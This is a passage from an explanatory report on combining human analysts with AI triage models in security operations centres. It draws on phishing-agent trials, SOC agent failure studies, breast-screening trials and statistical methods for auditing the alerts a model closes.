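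A theorem in Byun and Wilder (2026), *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, makes it clearer where a threshold comes from. They study estimates of a quantity, such as the probability of an event, rather than yes-or-no answers. If a team knows exactly how two sources relate to each other and to the truth, then any information in the second source that isn't already in the first reduces the average error, whatever the correlation. A threshold appears when the team is unsure how good the added source is and wants a guarantee that using it won't make things worse. In their set-up, a person is adding an AI of uncertain quality. The mathematics is the same if a strong model is the starting point and the analyst is the uncertain addition. In that version, a guaranteed gain exists only if

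γ < δ × (share of the variation in the model's estimates that is error)

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the analyst's estimates and the truth. When the errors are independent or negatively correlated, the condition holds as long as the analyst is known to be at least somewhat informative. When they are positively correlated it gets harder to meet as the model improves, because the share of error on the right-hand side shrinks. A SOC seldom learns the truth about the alerts it closes, so it is usually in the uncertain position.

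Byun and Wilder also compared real forecasts by people and by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, on a large set of questions about future events. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.96, and a cautious combination of the forecasts did no better than people's forecasts after a statistical correction. Byun and Wilder tried several ways of prompting the models to reason differently from people, but the correlation turned from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

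### What choosing between answers leaves out

The ceiling applies only to picking one of two finished answers. Guo and colleagues' bounds exclude discussion that produces new answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that when there are more than two possible answers, a team can settle on one that neither member proposed at first. For example, an analyst may suspect malware and a model a stolen password, and in comparing notes they may find that the cause is a misconfigured backup job. The ceiling also didn't apply to the hints that got the hacking agent unstuck in the capture-the-flag contest, because the person didn't supply a rival answer.

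Pooling evidence can also lead to a decision that neither party would reach alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented medical example that also applies to rare attacks. One patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI, using independent evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both do, it is 83.1%. The increase would be smaller if they shared evidence.

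### Knowing something the model doesn't

A person can be right where a model is wrong because the model misread the evidence or never had it. Better models misread evidence less often, but someone still has to supply the evidence they lack.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise with an ideal predictor. This imaginary model has the true probability of each answer given its inputs and picks the most likely one. By definition, a person can be right more often than it only by using information that isn't among those inputs.

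In a SOC, that information might be a planned system change. Suppose 100 alerts look identical in the logs, each showing an administrator's account signing in to dozens of servers at night. In 60 of them an intruder has stolen the account, and in the other 40 the IT department is moving a database. The best possible model with access only to the logs would give each alert a 60% chance of being an attack, call all 100 attacks and be right 60 times. An analyst who has the IT department's calendar could get nearly all of them right. The tunnelling alerts in the university SOC were a real case of this kind.

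This affects the choice between designs because a deferral rule assigns each case before the person has looked at it, normally using only the information the model has. Suppose the analyst on duty has the calendar for half of these alerts, and gets 95% right with it and 45% without it. The rule can't distinguish the two halves, so it compares the analyst's average of 70% with the model's 60% and sends all 100 alerts to the analyst, who gets 70 right. If the rule could take into account when the analyst had the calendar, it would leave the other half to the model, and the two together would get 77 or 78 right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule without access to the person's extra information generally falls short in this way.

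Combining the person's answer with the model's avoids the problem, because the person's answer already reflects what they know. But the person then has to judge every case, so this loses the labour savings of deferral.

Combining works less well when the person and the model share their evidence. For each possible answer, a common formula multiplies the model's probability by how often people respond as this person did when that answer is true. This treats the person's opinion as new evidence, so if the model has already extracted everything from the shared evidence, the formula counts part of it twice and gives an overconfident result. Researchers tested this on photographs of skin lesions, using other models in place of people. When the stand-in was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated image model gave the best combined results. When the stand-in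 was given the same photograph as the image model, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version of that model.

### What changes as the model improves

The radiologists who read X-rays with an AI made the same mistake, treating its opinion as independent of their own. Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake implies as models improve. They imagine a large pool of equally noisy clues about some quantity. The person and the model each receive some of the clues and report the average. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person also has. If the model improves by drawing more clues at random from the same sources, λ stays roughly constant, because the person already has about the same share of the added clues.

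Let p stand for the information everyone has at the start, h for what the person's clues add and m for what the model's add. (Information here is precision, one divided by the variance of the error.) The average squared errors are then

person alone: 1/(p + h)

model alone: 1/(p + m)

assisted person: 1/(p + h + m) + 2λm/(p + h + m)²

The last term is the price of overlap. It combines the smaller amount of new information in the model's report with the damage from counting shared clues twice. If p and h are both set to 1, a model with m = 2 has twice the person's information, and the formulas give these ranges:

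| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | m below 5.7 | m above 5.7 |
| 45% | never | m below 1.5 | m above 1.5 |
| 67% | m below 0.68 | m from 0.68 to 1.10 | m above 1.10 |
| 85% | m below 1 | never | m above 1 |

Below 50% overlap, even a weak model helps the person. Between 50% and an upper limit (75% with these values), a weak model makes the person worse, but a somewhat better one helps. Above that limit, showing the person the model's report is never the best choice, and the work should go from the person alone to the model alone once the model is stronger. When the model is stronger than the person (m above 1), the assisted person is the best choice over a wide range of m at 10% overlap, but over hardly any at 67%.

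In this theory, the model alone is more accurate than a person assisted by it only because people double-count the clues they share with the model. A person who discounted those clues correctly would always do at least as well as the model, since extra information never hurts someone who uses it properly. Training analysts to do this, or marking which parts of a model's report are new to them, would widen the range in which assistance helps. But nobody has measured λ for a SOC, and the theory assumes that people weigh the model's report correctly in every other respect, which the radiologists didn't, so the exact boundaries shouldn't be taken literally.

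Overlap also changes when a team gives its model new sources. If the SOC connects the model to the IT department's calendar, the model stops misclassifying planned changes as attacks, but the analyst loses an advantage over it. The connection is still worth making if accuracy is the only aim.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, suggest training models to predict what people miss, but see a problem when the person keeps the final say. They argue from earlier experiments that people lose trust in a model that contradicts them where they feel sure, even if they are wrong, and may then ignore it in the cases where they need it. They propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to be accurate where they are not. In a test built from real data on people's accuracy and confidence,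 this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over an ordinary model, but it leaves people's confident mistakes uncorrected.

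## What happens when the model sorts the cases first?

In AI-first triage, teams can use the model's output in three ways. With ordering, people still read every case but start with those the model rates most suspicious. With graded reading, the model's score determines how much human attention a case gets, for example one reader or two. With closing, the model resolves the cases it classifies as harmless and people read only the rest.

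The choice between closing and ordering matters for the laptop alert from two in the morning, which the model called harmless with 97% confidence. If the model closes the alerts it calls harmless, no analyst will see this one, but if it only orders them by risk, an analyst will probably reach it. The 9,700 alerts that the model called harmless contain 10 real threats, so their average risk is about 0.1%, and the laptop's 3% risk puts it near the top of them. If the model is well calibrated, at most 333 of those alerts can have a risk that high, because 333 alerts at 3% already account for all 10 threats. An analyst working down the list would then reach the laptop within the first 633 alerts, including the 300 that the model flagged.

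Sorting the alerts changes the outcome only if people stop before the end of the list. A team that reads all 10,000 alerts will make much the same decisions in any order, though sorting lets it reach the real attacks sooner. But Fuchs reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts get no investigation. In that situation, a model that sorts the alerts is in effect closing the ones it ranks lowest.

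### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft sells a phishing agent that closes the emails it classifies as harmless. Bono, a Microsoft employee, tested it with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and could not change earlier answers. Pay depended on combined speed and accuracy, and ranged from $35 for most people who made an honest effort to $85 for the top tenth.

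Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI. The blind group (59) got the agent's flagged emails first, without knowing that an agent had sorted them. The aware group (56) got the same order and also saw the agent's verdict on each email, with a short explanation. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

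The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the trial's pool, so Bono planted some for analysts to catch. To create a miss, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation that would suit a harmless email of the same kind. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a real one. Bono created ten misses and five false alarms. Every queue contained one of each, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly. This put the agent's precision and recall at 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

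The results below include F1, a score that combines precision and recall (their harmonic mean) and equals 1 when both are perfect.

| | Analysts without the agent | Agent closes emails, no agent errors | Agent closes emails, 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

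No analyst worked under the design in the two right-hand columns. Those figures come from Bono's recalculation, which combines the aware group's answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. This assumes that analysts would judge a flagged email the same way if the agent had already closed the others. They might not, since someone who knows that most of the flagged emails are malicious may be more willing to confirm that one is.

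The speed gain comes mainly from the higher share of malicious emails in the agent's pile. About 12% of the emails in the pool were malicious, compared with all of those the agent flagged, so analysts working from the agent's pile saw 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email read. They also caught a larger share of the malicious emails they saw than the control group did. But they spent longer on each email, which reduced the overall gain to 6.5 times as many malicious emails caught per minute.

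Bono attributes 83% of the benefit to sorting and the other 17% to seeing the model's verdicts and explanations. The 83% comes from the blind group, who had the same queue without verdicts or explanations. These analysts read every email, so putting the malicious ones first saved them no time. The saving appears only when the calculation leaves out the other 20 emails, so the 83% reflects the benefit of closing emails rather than ordering them.

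### Why closing caps recall

When the agent closes emails, a team catches an attack only if the agent flags it and an analyst then confirms it. Therefore

recall = (agent's recall) × (share of its true alarms that analysts confirm)

Analysts in the aware group confirmed 88% of the agent's true alarms. The team's recall is therefore 1.00 × 0.88 = 0.88 with a perfect agent and 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70 with an agent that catches 80% of attacks, as in the table. Analysts can only confirm alarms the agent raises, so the team can never catch more attacks than the agent alone. Letting the model close alerts is the same as the rule from the 10,000-alert queue that both the model and the analyst must flag a threat, except that analysts don't have to read the alerts the model has cleared.

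Analysts who had the agent's verdicts reached a recall of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for unaided analysts. The agent alone caught every malicious email in the pool, and the 12-point drop from its recall came entirely from analysts overruling correct verdicts.

An agent that makes mistakes gives the analysts something to correct. Suppose it has 80% precision and recall and faces 500 emails, 100 of them malicious. The aware group's rates then give these results:

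| | Malicious emails caught (of 100) | Harmless emails flagged (of 400) | Emails people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent closes, people check what it flagged | 70 | 11 | 100 |
| People check everything, with verdicts in view | 81 | 64 | 500 |

Checking the flagged emails removes nine false alarms but loses ten attacks. By the trial's own four-to-one scoring, the check does more harm than good. It also falls just short of the break-even condition for human review. When a model is right about 80% of the emails it flags, a reviewer must overturn its false alarms at more than four times the rate of its true ones. The analysts overturned 46% of the agent's false alarms and 12% of its true ones, a ratio of 3.8. The 46% is imprecise because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm.

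A team could keep the time savings and miss fewer attacks by making flagged emails harder to dismiss than to confirm, for instance by requiring a colleague to agree to each dismissal, though the trial didn't test this.

The trial was too small to show that closing is safe with an agent that is 80% accurate. Recall was nine points lower with that agent than in the control group, or four points lower after adjusting for experience. (The least experienced analysts had higher recall, probably because junior staff do more of this work.) Bono concludes that the productivity gains came without a loss of protection, because the difference in recall was not statistically significant. But the reported p-value of 0.50 implies a margin of error of roughly 11 or 12 points either way, so the data are also compatible with a loss of 15 points.

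### The attacks that analysts overlooked

The planted misses measure over-reliance directly, because the control group judged the same emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Analysts who saw the agent's "not malicious" verdict overlooked 46% of these emails, compared with 17% in the control group.

The agent's wrong "malicious" verdicts, by contrast, had no clear effect. Aware analysts accepted 54% of the planted false alarms, and the control group wrongly called 48% of the same emails malicious, a difference well within chance. The verdicts may have changed little because many analysts would have made the same mistake without them.

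Bono argues from these results that people need not read emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it. The trial's rates make this less clear, because aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses. That is why the bottom row of the table shows 11 more attacks caught than the row above. To find those 11, people would have to read 400 more emails and would raise 53 more false alarms. Some organisations would accept that, at least for emails sent to staff who can approve large payments.

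The real benefit of reading everything is probably smaller. The planted misses were emails that the agent had recognised as malicious, and they were no harder to catch than the others. Control analysts caught 83% of them and 82% of the other malicious emails. A real miss is an email that the agent got wrong, perhaps because an attacker carefully made it look ordinary, and people are more likely to get that kind wrong too.

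### Why agents close real attacks

Analysts can't catch attacks that the model dismisses, so the safety of letting a model close alerts depends on why models dismiss them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* examined this on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through ordinary monitoring software and gave each AI agent one alert at a time. The agent searched the logs for evidence and decided whether to dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. No analysts took part, so the results cover only the model's recall, the first factor in the recall formula.

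Five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made up to three searches and then answered, missed the fewest. Even flawless analysts could not have raised its recall above about 60%.

The five designs together missed 602 attacks, 211 of them after investigations that retrieved no records. One design, ReAct, chooses each search based on the previous result. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one query matched nothing, perhaps because it covered the wrong hour or machine, but the agents treated it as support for closing the alert.

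A team watching overall accuracy might not notice this habit, because most alerts are harmless. Investigations without any records also produced 937 correct dismissals, so dismissing an alert because a search found nothing was right about 82% of the time.

Having the agent review its own answer made its decisions less accurate. In one design, the review step corrected 16 errors and introduced 79. In another, it corrected 25 and introduced 132. Only about one in six of these changes was right, and review needs half to break even. The agents also investigated dismissals no more thoroughly than escalations, although a dismissed alert may never get another look. In four of the five designs, the agents made fewer successful searches for the alerts they dismissed than for those they escalated.

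The researchers then built AIDA, a system designed to address these failures. One instance of the model gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second instance, which receives the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision or requests more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that the activity was innocent or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert without such evidence. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

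AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts (seven) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other designs. The extra load was worthwhile because most of it was attacks. The published rates imply that the simplest design sent analysts 135 alerts, of which 134 were attacks, while AIDA sent 230, of which 218 were attacks. The 95 additional alerts included 84 additional attacks. Attacks made up 18% of this set, so any system that caught them all would have had to send analysts at least 18% of the alerts, and the other designs sent fewer mainly because they missed so many attacks.

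The load would differ in a typical SOC, where attacks are rarer. AIDA flagged 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rates, it would flag 97 of the 100 threats and about 116 harmless alerts in the earlier queue of 10,000. That is about 213 alerts in total, compared with the 300 that the model in that example passes on.

Much of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the debate between instances. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering instance alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. Adding the other two instances reduced false alarms from five to one but took more than five times as much computation. The evidence-gathering instance is told that dismissal is the higher-stakes decision, and that an alert isn't harmless just because a search finds no related events.

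The 3.1% miss rate mostly reflects how AIDA handled two noisy kinds of website scanning, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA caught all but three of those, but it missed four of the other five: all three alerts about an intruder probing for open services, and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate. But a team that lets a model close alerts should measure recall separately for each kind of attack, because the common kinds dominate the average and the rare ones may come later in an intrusion. Three of the seven missed alerts had log lines identical, apart from times and process numbers, to those from harmless activity, so AIDA could not have identified them as attacks from the log line alone.

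Newer models do well when they don't have to find the evidence themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts paired with a recording of the relevant network traffic. On 100 alerts, half of them attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught every attack and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless alerts, or 8%. But the test left out finding the evidence, the step at which the GPT-4.1 agents failed. Attacks also made up a larger share of the test than they would of a real queue. If the model flagged 8% of harmless alerts in the 10,000-alert example, it would raise nearly 800 false alarms for 100 threats.

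*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a trained classifier that cut the number of alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months. The reported false-negative rate was 1.36% over millions of alerts, which is lower than AIDA's 3.1%, though on different alerts. But such a rate can include only the misses that somebody identified, and finding misses among the alerts that analysts aren't shown requires auditing.

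### Breast screening with a reader for every image

The largest trial of AI-first triage is MASAI, a Swedish trial in breast screening, where, as in a SOC, people look through thousands of ordinary cases for a few serious ones. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI compared this double reading with a system in which an AI decides which mammograms need the second radiologist.

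*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, commercial software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about 7% of the total, so a person read every examination.

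The radiologists could see the score from the start. For examinations scoring 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to switch these marks on only after reading the image without them. They were also told to call back women in roughly the top 1% by risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
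|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They called back only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instructions. The software's top score would have made a poor decision rule by itself, because calling back everyone who scored 10 would have meant 3,800 women instead of 1,110.

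Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores. They expected the scores to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and overlook fewer cancers in high-risk ones. This relies on the same suggestibility that led Bono's analysts to overlook planted misses. The danger is that a radiologist will be less careful with a low-risk image that does contain a cancer.

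The final results put a limit on that danger. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It may have been visible on the earlier image or may have grown since. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly met that goal, with an estimated decrease of 12% and a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

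Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), which corresponds to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have led to a diagnosis within the follow-up period otherwise. Some were probably caught early enough to make treatment easier, since many were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive type of pre-invasive growth did not become more common. Others might never have made anyone ill. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of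 the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, so it is still unclear how many of the additional cancers were worth finding.

MASAI shows that graded reading can replace a large share of human work without a detectable loss. It doesn't show how much of the higher detection came from sorting, because readers in the AI group also saw the AI's marks and scores. It also doesn't compare the combined system with the AI alone. The work it removed was a second reading, but most SOCs have at most one analyst per alert, so removing a reader would mean that no person reads the alert.

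### Leaving images unread

Germany's PRAIM study is larger than MASAI but less rigorous, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Two radiologists read every examination, and each could use either their usual software or Vara's. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of them used Vara's. That software had two functions. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%: if a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.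 Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of the 2,233 examinations where they saw this alert, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. (Such an alert is close to having the AI as an extra reader, a design with trials of its own.)

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Slightly fewer women in the AI group had to come back for tests. Much of the difference in detection comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used Vara's software for the examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual program for the rest, which left the control group with more suspicious images. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to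 comparable examinations. The result held up under several alternative methods, but it still depends on a correction that a randomised trial would not have needed.

PRAIM also provides rare evidence on how people read cases that a model has cleared. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, a rate nearly twice as high. This resembles the phishing analysts' lapses on emails that the agent had cleared. But the numbers are small and the difference is barely statistically significant. Radiologists may also have switched to their usual software when an image tagged normal looked odd, which would have moved cancers into the control group.

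Eisemann and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect of closing, by recalculating the results as if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer women called back and 56.7% less reading. The AI group would have lost 20 of its 1,679 detected cancers, the ones radiologists found in examinations tagged normal. If radiologists would have found more without the tag, the loss would be larger but still modest, at about 36 cancers, or 2%, based on the control group's rate. These figures are calculated, like the corresponding ones from Microsoft's trial. They also leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because PRAIM had not yet followed the women long enough to count interval cancers.

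A Spanish trial has since tested closing alongside standard double reading. According to the abstract, which cancer.fr reproduces, mammograms from 31,301 women went through both procedures in parallel. In the AI procedure, examinations that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and radiologists double-read the rest with AI support. This reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it also increased cancer detection by 15% and the number of women called back by nearly 15%. The additional detections must have come from the AI's help with the third of examinations that people still read, since an unread image never leads to a detection. Because every woman also had a standard double reading, the trial could test closing without relying on the AI to clear anyone.

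Eye screening has gone further. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which software checked for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, enough to meet the trial's preset targets for the US regulator.

Official advice on mammograms has so far gone no further than graded reading. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, report that an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, instead of double reading for all. At least one radiologist would still read every image, as in MASAI.

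## How much must people audit to know what the model misses?

By auditing the cases a model has closed, people can estimate how often it misses a threat and catch some of the missed threats before they do damage. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many cases they check, but catching more of the missed threats requires checking a larger share of the closed cases. A SOC that closes a million alerts a year could learn a lot about its model from 6,000 random checks, but those checks would catch less than 1% of what the model missed.

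### Estimating the miss rate

Suppose a share r of the closed alerts are missed threats, and an auditor who never makes mistakes checks n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no threats is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance is about 5% when rn = 3. If the auditor finds no misses, the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a sample less than one time in 20. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

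Threats are so rare among closed alerts that the rule demands very large samples. Take a better model than the one in the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, one that catches 95 of the 100 threats. It leaves five among roughly 9,700 closed alerts, a rate of about 0.05%. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 5,800 clean checks. At ten minutes per check, that is about six months' work for one analyst. Smaller samples allow much weaker conclusions:

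| Checks, all clean | Miss rate is below | Threats missed, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 91% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5 | 95% |

In this queue, a model could miss half of all attacks even if fewer than 1% of the alerts it dismisses are attacks. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only 0.01% of alerts are linked to true attacks. At that rate, people would have to check about 600,000 dismissed alerts without finding an attack to confirm 95% recall.

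A model with exactly 95% recall would also be very unlikely to pass the test, because the auditor would find about three of its five misses in 5,800 checks. To have an even chance of passing, the model would have to miss only about one threat in 100. An audit that finds threats is still useful, but the limit rises from 3/n to 4.7/n for one threat, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

The 3/n rule treats the sample as a small part of an endless stream, which suits a team that wants to know how the model will do on future alerts. A team that only wants to know what is left in this one pile needs fewer checks, because they cover a large part of the pile. About 3,800 clean checks would rule out more than five missed threats. A team could also spread the work out, reaching 5,800 checks in two months at 100 a day, though the result means little if the model or the attacks change in the meantime.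 Statistical methods that guarantee a limit on a model's error rate, such as conformal prediction, also require this work, because they need cases for which somebody has established the truth.

### Checking more where misses are likely

A team can reduce the work by checking a larger share of the closed alerts that the model scored as more suspicious. Suppose four of the five missed threats are among the 700 closed alerts with the highest scores, just below the model's threshold, and one is among the other 9,000. The auditor checks half of the 700 and 5% of the 9,000, or 800 alerts in all. To correct for the uneven sampling, each threat found is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a threat from the suspicious group counts as two and one from the rest counts as 20. The estimate is right on average, and about as precise as one from 1,700 checks spread evenly. The auditor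 would also catch two of the five threats on average, compared with 0.4 from 800 evenly spread checks.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, used the same technique to study test images at an airport. Security staff had missed about 12% of the images, too few for a good comparison, so the researchers made missed images 25% of their sample and then adjusted the results.

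The savings depend on the model having low confidence when it misses a threat. In the example, even if the team checked 450 of the 9,000 least suspicious alerts and found no threats, that group could still contain 60. It includes any attack that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence, which a team that audited only near the threshold would never find. The team therefore needs to give every closed alert some chance of being audited.

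### Should the auditor see the model's verdict?

Random audits catch few of the threats a model misses. A 10% sample of the closed alerts contains a tenth of the missed threats on average, so even a perfect auditor would raise this model's recall only from 95% to 95.5%. Real auditors also overlook some of the threats in the sample, and how many they overlook may depend on whether they know what the model decided.

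Bono reports that in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts caught 54% of the planted misses when they saw the agent's verdict and 83% when they didn't. But the analysts who didn't see the verdict cleared only 65% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 86% for those who did.

Take the earlier example of 500 emails, where the agent closes 400 and 20 of those are malicious. If people audit all 400, the trial's rates give:

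| | Missed attacks caught (of 20) | Harmless emails flagged (of 380) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors see the verdict | 11 | 53 |
| Auditors don't see it | 17 | 133 |

Hiding the verdict catches about six more attacks but raises 80 more false alarms, or roughly 14 for each additional attack caught. That ratio rises steeply when misses are rarer. If one closed email in 1,000 were malicious, a blind audit of 1,000 emails would flag about 350, and at most one of them would be an attack.

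The verdict seems to have changed how readily analysts called an email malicious more than how well they could tell malicious emails from harmless ones. In signal detection theory, d′ measures the ability to tell them apart. It comes to about 1.3 for the unaided analysts and 1.2 for those who saw the verdict, a small difference given the size of the trial. Auditors who can see the verdict might therefore catch nearly as many attacks if they were told to flag anything doubtful, though nobody tested this in the trial.

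Blind auditing is better for estimating the miss rate. If an auditor recognises only a share q of the threats in a sample of n, finding none puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3/(qn) instead of 3/n. Confirming 95% recall in the alert queue would take about 10,800 checks if q is 54%, which is more than the number of closed alerts, but about 7,000 if q is 83%. A second person can then investigate the cases the blind auditor flagged, which keeps false alarms out of the estimate.

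To hide the model's verdict from the auditor, the team has to mix in some alerts that the model flagged. If the audit contains only closed alerts, the auditor knows that the model classified all of them as harmless, even with the label removed from the screen.

### Testing the auditors

The 83% is probably too optimistic for a real audit, because people overlook more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). A fifth of the emails in the trial were malicious, while about one in 2,000 of the closed alerts in the example is a threat. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had one, although readers found the same cancers when half the cases did. A review of research on deceptive messages, *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, likewise concludes that attackers have the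 advantage where attacks are infrequent.

Airports deal with this problem by planting threats. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. After the security officer responds, the system reveals whether the threat was planted and records the result. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers detected 88% of the planted threats.

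A SOC could do the same by adding known attacks to the audit sample. Some of these could be the flagged alerts it mixes in to keep auditors blind. The share that auditors catch is an estimate of q, which the team can use to correct its miss rate. With 50 planted cases and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a team would need to pool results across auditors or over several months.

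Planted cases may also make auditors more attentive. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens full of letters for a rare T or O. Adding trials that always contained a target raised detection in the ordinary trials, from 68.7% to 74.4% in one experiment, with no increase in false alarms. The benefit appeared whether or not participants were told afterwards where the target was, so it probably arose mainly because targets seemed more common.

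Planting targets helped participants find only the kind of target that was planted. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding an O. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. If this carries over to security work, planting only phishing alerts in an audit would train auditors to look for phishing. However, the participants were students looking for simple shapes, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting several kinds of weapon would help people find weapons in general.

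Planted cases also have to look real. In the airport study, 51 officers rated 600 planted images. After correction for oversampling, 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An officer who recognizes such fakes can score well without being good at finding weapons. Bono's planted misses were probably easier to spot than an agent's real ones.

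Fatigue also favours short audit sessions spread over the week. A newsletter from the security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of airport officers whose hit rate on planted threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. Someone also has to collect the results. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that individual airports had not sent all their test results to the national database, which made the data less useful for improving training.

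A high score on planted cases shows that the auditors are paying attention, but not how many attacks the model misses, because the team chose the cases. Running simulated attacks on the network and having the model judge the resulting alerts would test its recall directly, but only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to simulate.

### Discarded documents in lawsuits

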